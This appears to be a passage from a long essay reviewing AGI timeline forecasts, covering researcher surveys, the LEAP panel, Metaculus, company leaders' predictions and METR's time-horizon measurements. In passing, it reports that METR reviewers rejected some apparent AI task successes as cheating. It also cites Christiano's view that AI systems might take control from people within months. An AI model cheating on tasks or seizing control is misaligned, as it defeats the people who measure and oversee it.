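He prefers to take the median probability for each year and to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is not at all confident that the median is better than the mean, but he has a stronger case for reporting both questions together. He found that people had quoted the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, so many readers have seen only the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

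Forecasts also depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. The fitted curve above gives HLMI an 81% chance within 40 years, but respondents asked directly for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 50%. Across all respondents, those who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and give them equal weight, so the headline year of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

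### The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are nearly the same milestone, but the dates by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of arriving were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Averaging widens the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but the gap exists without it. Among respondents who named years, the median time until a 50% chance of arrival was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

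The survey assigned each person to only one of the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI. Something about the questions must have led them to such different dates.

The FAOL group may have been thinking about deployment. Employers, unions and regulators could keep people in their jobs long after a machine can do the work, and a forecaster who had this in mind would give a late date. The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" was meant to rule this out, but from testing the questions, Grace and colleagues think some people may still have read FAOL as requiring adoption. They also suspect that the word "occupation" made people think of physical work more than "task" did.

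Another difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. This probably explains little of the gap. The combined forecast gave HLMI a roughly 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, and FAOL roughly 20%. If the two are the same event, the assumption could explain the whole gap only if the FAOL group expected a 60% chance of a disaster serious enough to stop it from arriving by then.

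The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, people had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last. These questions direct attention to the hardest cases, while someone asked about "every task" without them may picture a few typical tasks and overlook harder ones such as surgery. If so, the FAOL dates are the more carefully considered ones.

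The most common category of job that respondents named was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science, health care and management. Many AI researchers evidently thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated. AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics, so thinking about a hard case did not make these respondents more accurate about which jobs would be hard to automate.

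The survey team made a third estimate by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it, then projecting the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This projection is too long if progress is speeding up, but it could be too short for HLMI, because each respondent described a single area and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

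Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast of how long human-level AI will take to spread. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite being told not to, but nobody has measured how many.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and released it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so forecast dates kept moving earlier, as they had between 2022 and 2023.

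People who doubt short timelines often cite a survey in a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. This result supports the hidden-obstacle argument's premise that the remaining gaps need new concepts. But the question was about a method and included no date. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 if she thought the missing ideas would come quickly. "Current approaches" also referred to those of early 2025, and developers have added to them since.

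In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared what Anthropic staff and the American public expect of AI. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Part of the difference in the second result comes from the respondents' jobs. Anthropic's staff do a lot of programming and other desk work, which AI does well, so a programmer and a nurse could agree about the future of AI and still answer differently. The Nobel question avoids this problem, and the answers to it still show a wide difference in belief. Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many stand to gain if it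 succeeds.

Researchers' views on how fast AI ought to advance may have shifted too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% of those who answered chose slower progress, while 39% chose faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the change is hard to measure. These preferences bear on timelines that assume nobody will deliberately slow AI down, although they are not forecasts themselves.

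### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A reader objected that 85% of the people contacted had not taken part, and suspected that many researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the related worry that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to respond to these surveys, the dates they forecast will be too early.

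AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the payment gave people without strong opinions a reason to take part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few left in protest at the questions. The 15% response rate is also ordinary for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and its results suggest a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

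An ordinary response rate can still produce an unrepresentative sample, so comparisons between groups are more useful. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than people who had studied elsewhere. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the combined date earlier, not later as critics suspect. AI Impacts' most direct check was on extinction risk. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole sample. Running the same check on the HLMI dates would better address the worry about timelines.

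AI Impacts also points out that few respondents were enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is a good reply to the charge of biased selection, but it makes another problem worse, because more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the question they were answering. A researcher who trains translation models knows what is hard about translation, but not necessarily how fast computing power will grow, how much companies will spend, or how to turn a hunch into a calibrated probability.

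Respondents seem not to have compared their forecasts with each other. Among those who named years, the middle 70% put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI anywhere from 7 to 50 years away. Yet only 10% of those asked said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about this date.

AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that governments still have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, but only if some guesses are too high and others too low.

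Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have proven forecasting skill but usually know less about AI, had expected even less. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill. Standing panels such as LEAP ask both groups the same questions, which makes the comparison easier to repeat.

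If researchers in 2023 made the same kind of error, their estimate of 2047 is more likely to be too late than too early for the parts of HLMI that a computer can do on its own. The argument is weaker for physical work, which HLMI also requires, because AI has produced fewer surprises there.

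## Forecasting panels, public predictions and how they have scored

Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast about 2047 was right. Some groups therefore survey the same people repeatedly, asking about the next year or two as well as the distant future. Enough of the short-term questions have now been resolved to judge the forecasters, most of whom underestimated AI progress.

### How the LEAP panel works

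The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts, whom they chose as the kind of people policymakers would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Of the 277 experts who took part in the second round, only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The mix seems to matter little, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups' forecasts.

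A new wave of questions goes out about once a month. For questions about quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and usually a low and a high one. In an early wave, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gave a low estimate of 9%, meaning a 25% chance that the true figure will be below 9%. Once the true figures are known, the organisers can check how close the middle estimates came and whether about half of the outcomes fell between the low and high estimates.

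The Brier score is a common measure of forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 7% scores 0.86. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Others did well on a public forecasting website. Researchers have found that superforecasters stay accurate from year to year on geopolitical questions, but their record on AI is less impressive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 short-run forecasts that 169 people made in 2022.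 Overall, superforecasters did no better than specialists, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

The panel's money comes from Craig Falls and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. But Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, co-wrote the panel's first paper, so the project includes people with different views on AI.

### The wave of April and May 2026

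Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming it does happen, the median expert's forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

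The experts gave a 20% chance that human-level AI won't arrive this century. Allowing for that, their overall chance of its arrival is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but 2050 is too early to quote as the panel's even-odds date.

Superforecasters usually expect slightly less from AI than the experts do, so their earlier date is surprising. Their ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040 had also risen more than the experts' since the previous summer. On the panel's scale, a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7, and a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

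One forecast almost came true while the survey was still open. Panellists forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

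The next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the first, and the second, from June and July, was about AI's possible benefits. The 2050 date therefore shows what panellists believed in May, before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

### A disputed question about rapid progress

In LEAP's first wave, panellists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

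*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the panellists had answered a different question. They had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 15%) = 30%. A colleague who is sure that progress won't be rapid, but who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would give the same answer.

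At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too. Murphy and Ezra Karger, another organiser, corrected the wording of the results. They defended the design by saying that somebody has to be able to score the answers, and that people can count the panel's votes in 2030 even if they still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Karger also argued that the panel's collective view is worth more than any one member's, and that the error did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings.

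Both sides have a point. The 23% is not a probability of rapid progress and should not be quoted as one, but it came from one of 18 questions. titotal suggests also asking for the plain probability, which would take the organisers very little effort.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also pointed out that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that panellists had no option for less progress. Anyone who expected almost no progress had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the 28% may include people with much more sceptical views.

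In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment makes a milder complaint about a later wave, on when AI will forecast as well as superforecasters. It objects that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. Its main AGI question has nearly 2,000 forecasts and asks when a single system will meet four conditions. The system must:

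- pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median date was 50 years away. Over the year to February 2026, however, the dates moved two years later.

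80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people concerned about AI, thinks the definition is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. A system that could do any desk job would fail if it couldn't build the car, while a system that met all four conditions might still be unable to run a project for a month or have a new scientific idea. These differences partly explain the 17-year gap between Metaculus's 2033 and LEAP's 2050. People who enjoy forecasting AI are also more likely to visit Metaculus, which explains some of the gap too.

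Forecasts depend on who makes them, even when the definition stays the same. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the Metaculus definition by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very good record and much more interest in AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030.

Crowd forecasts have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, where events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted. The researchers also found consistent bias in some of the highest-stakes areas, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AGI.

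### What company leaders have predicted

The heads of AI companies have named much earlier dates. According to Murphy and colleagues, they forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious, forecasting five to ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast on July 25, 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period of runaway technological progress. Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Altman named no test that could prove him right or wrong, so nobody can score his remark.

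All of them gain if people believe their predictions. Altman and Amodei need investors to pay for computing power years before customers do, and an investor who expects AGI soon will accept large losses now. Amodei also argues that AI is dangerous and needs rules, and his case is more urgent if the dangers are near. Elon Musk raises money for his AI company, xAI, and much of the value of his carmaker, Tesla, depends on hopes for robots and self-driving cars. Hassabis depends less on outside investors, because Google's advertising business pays for his laboratory, but he still competes for researchers who want to work where AGI will be built. But they also see new models months before outsiders do.

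AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. By September, five had come due and four of those had failed:

- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years.
- Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
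- Altman predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, would join the workforce in 2025.
- Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction, in a bet against fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached it in the summer of 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

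The one-in-five success rate is less damning than it sounds because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be the boldest. The site also conflates two questions when it counts Hinton as wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17%. That growth makes his career advice look bad, but it is weak evidence about whether a machine could read scans better than a radiologist.

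Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic in his review of 18 months of forecasts. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If the same rule held over longer periods, a 2025 forecast of AGI in three years would imply arrival between 2028 and 2034, but nobody has tested the rule over periods that long.

### Todd's scorecard

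Todd, a writer, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He joined LEAP that August, so in his October 2026 review he scores his own forecasts as well as other people's.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| The same | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
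| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% success | Most LEAP panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work done with AI's help | Most LEAP panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
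| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large by now | Nothing large |

Todd did better on task length, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may turn out too high. He points out that *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

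Any review of forecasts this early will find more that were too slow than too fast. If someone forecasts that AI will score 75% by 2030 and it scores 94% in 2026, the forecast has already failed. If AI is progressing more slowly than the forecast implies, nobody will know for certain until 2030. This bias can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a reason not to treat Todd's tally as a fair sample of all AI forecasts.

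The figure for AI use at work is also hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues report showing panellists a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study whose later version put it at about 4.1%. A forecast of 4% therefore meant that use would double. If the 5.7% measures the same thing as the 4.1%, use grew by about 40%, so panellists may have expected AI to spread faster than it did.

### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

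Forecasters have sometimes predicted benchmark results accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked for forecasts of results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close on most other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The large errors were in forecasts for 2026 and beyond.

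Todd attributes his own errors to two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its old pace. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake is easier to see with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The best FrontierMath score was 2% at the start of 2025, or odds of about 0.02, and 40.7% at the end of the year, or odds of about 0.69. Extending that trend nine months to September 2026 gives 70% if the score rises by the same number of percentage points each month, and 91% if the odds grow by the same factor each month. The actual score was 94%.

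But the right method is easy to pick in hindsight. Just before 2025 began, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model, so a sensible forecaster could have defended starting from either 2% or 24%. The same odds calculation gives only 55% for September 2026 if it starts from 24%.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest error concerned research mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each, and mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved another, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came less than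 two years after the survey, when researchers had expected it to take almost 30.

LEAP's experts expected a shorter wait. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Todd had given it 7% by December 2027, expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If the solution holds, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

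In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the wave of results. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but when thousands of people make predictions, a few will be right about almost anything, so one success is little evidence that his next forecast will be right.

### Experts who changed their minds in November 2026

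METR's report on the speed of research inside Anthropic led several well-known people to bring their dates forward. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists some of those who revised their views that month:

- Paul Christiano, who had lost the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, now expected very rapid progress very soon, and thought AI systems might take control from people within 6 to 12 months.
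- Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who had argued in 2025 that AGI was not right around the corner, now expected superintelligence by 2030.
- The AI Futures Project moved a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, responded to the AI Futures Project's update by putting the chance of AI disrupting or ending normal life within a year at "maybe 20%" (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

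These reversals are closer to one piece of evidence than to several, because most of the people involved read the same METR report and one another's posts. Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are a move in the right direction, but asks why anyone needed METR to believe what the companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default.

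Revised forecasts are also not necessarily more accurate. During 2025, many of the same kind of people had moved their dates later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that developers had hoped the skill models gained from checkable problems in mathematics and programming would carry over to messier work, but by late 2025 it largely hadn't. Even so, short timelines are no longer easy to dismiss. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on responsible AI scepticism, Williams (2026) rejects the idea that people who expect human-level AI soon are charlatans.

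### What benchmark errors imply for AGI

If forecasters expected AI to do well on mathematics tests several years later than it did, their AGI dates may be too late as well. The size of that error depends on how much of AGI the tests cover. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks AGI is 24 years away, then learns that AI is improving twice as fast as she assumed. If the faster pace applies to everything AGI requires, her date moves from 2050 to 2038. If it applies only to skills that account for 10 of the 24 years, her date moves to 2045.

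LEAP's experts seem to believe something like the second case. In the spring, their median date for AI that could do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, two decades before their date for AGI. They evidently think most of the difficulty lies outside such tests. AGI by LEAP's definition has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that takes AI longest, and nobody can tell from a mathematics score how well AI will manage a school.

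The mathematics results count against them to some extent, because solving an open problem takes new ideas, and people had often said that tests with known answers fail to measure originality. But proofs can be checked by others, unlike much of what managers, negotiators and teachers do. The panel's date of 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early, but the benchmark record can't show whether it is wrong by five years or twenty.

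### Why the economic forecasts held up

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. These were easier to predict than benchmark scores. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, so a forecast of more of the same is usually close, whereas a new benchmark can go from almost 0% to almost 100% in two years. AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the US economy, so revenue could have been double the forecast without making the GDP forecasts wrong.

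The forecasters may also have been right for the wrong reason. Someone who expected AI to have little effect on the economy because it would stay weak was right about the economy but wrong about AI. If she had known in 2025 that AI would be solving famous mathematical problems a year later, she might have forecast a boom. In that case, her success would not be evidence that she understands how fast AI spreads. Forecasters deserve more credit if, like Todd, they expected rapid progress and still predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

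LEAP's panellists expect a long delay before AI has its full economic effect, even if the technology advances quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives their forecasts from June and July 2026 for a world where AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. In that world, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Growth of 5% would be more than double the recent rate, but modest for economies that have had such capable AI for 20 years.

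## Forecasts built from measured trends in AI capability

Panels such as LEAP rely mainly on their members' judgement. A trend forecast instead starts from repeated measurements of an ability over several years. The forecaster fits a curve to the results and extends it to estimate when the ability will reach a chosen level. Someone still has to judge which ability to measure and what level of it would amount to human-level AI.

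### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own test runs.

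The AI then attempts more than a hundred tasks six times each, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and the curve gives the AI's chance of success on a task of any length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

A common way to write such a curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Taking 16 hours as exact makes *b* about 0.85, and the curve then gives these chances:

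| Time a skilled person needs | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 167 hours | 12% |

The same model therefore has a horizon of two working days or four minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, so METR doesn't report one, and the top row is only inferred from the curve.

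A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks varies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

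### Extending the trend to a month of work

In its first analysis, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update used a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was almost the same for the whole period, at 196.5 days, but fell to 130.8 days for models released from 2023 onwards. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, a forecaster can use the same doubling time for both.

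A working month is about 167 hours, based on a 2,000-hour working year. To get from 3.1 hours to 167, the horizon must grow 54-fold, which takes about 5.75 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months if it doubles every seven. If we count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI would do month-long tasks with 80% success in March 2028 at the faster rate or August 2029 at the slower one.

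METR published new results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, as it was for Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is now about 8 hours.

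| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, April 2026, 80% success | 5.75 | End of 2027 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| 8 hours, November 2026, 80% success (estimated) | 4.4 | March 2028 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026, 50% success (assumed) | 2.1 | July 2027 | July 2027 | Early 2028 |

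The two rows for 80% success nearly agree, so the trend seems to have roughly held through 2026. If the 8-hour estimate is right, AI has reached a level that LEAP's median expert in the spring did not expect until 2030.

METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. Metavert reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 after a correction, and that on tasks longer than eight hours reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. But errors of this size hardly affect the forecast. The Opus correction is about a quarter of a doubling, or one month. Even if every horizon were half as long as measured, AI would need only one more doubling to reach month-long tasks.

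The choice of curve and period matters much more. METR found that an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a curve that gets steeper and steeper. It did not use a curve that levels off, because growth had not yet slowed and the data could not be used to estimate where the ceiling might be. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves on results held back from the fitting and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace has therefore changed at least once during the period forecasters extrapolate from, and it could change again in either direction.

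### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a task that takes them 8 hours may take much less time for an employee who knows the project.

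METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even a large gap can mean a fairly short delay. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level, which would take just over two years at four months per doubling. If the horizon in that occupation doubles only once a year, it would take more than six years.

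The November results included work that is harder to grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

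A model that reaches a month on METR's scale may therefore be unable to replace an employee for a month. The trend is better evidence about work with checkable results, such as much of programming, than about AGI in general. Some forecasters think that AI able to do programming and other AI research may be enough to bring AGI much closer.

### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's model, introduced earlier, accounts separately for AI's own contribution to research, which a straight extrapolation of the time horizon does not. In the model, better AI does more of the coding and makes better decisions about which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. That speeds up the search for better methods, which produces better AI, which speeds up the search again. But experiments need computing power, which grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour, and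 good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

After *AI 2027*, the group's forecasts moved later and then much earlier. Kokotajlo's median first slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030, but in August 2026 he gave the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, the most bullish forecast in the group. By November 10 they all thought the SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Less than a year earlier, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been mid-2032, so he now expected the SAR at least four years before his old date for the Automated Coder.

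Lifland and colleagues say that the biggest single reason was METR's report on research at Anthropic. They turned it into dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point of AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
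| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of these methods depend on information about one company, much of it from the company itself.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

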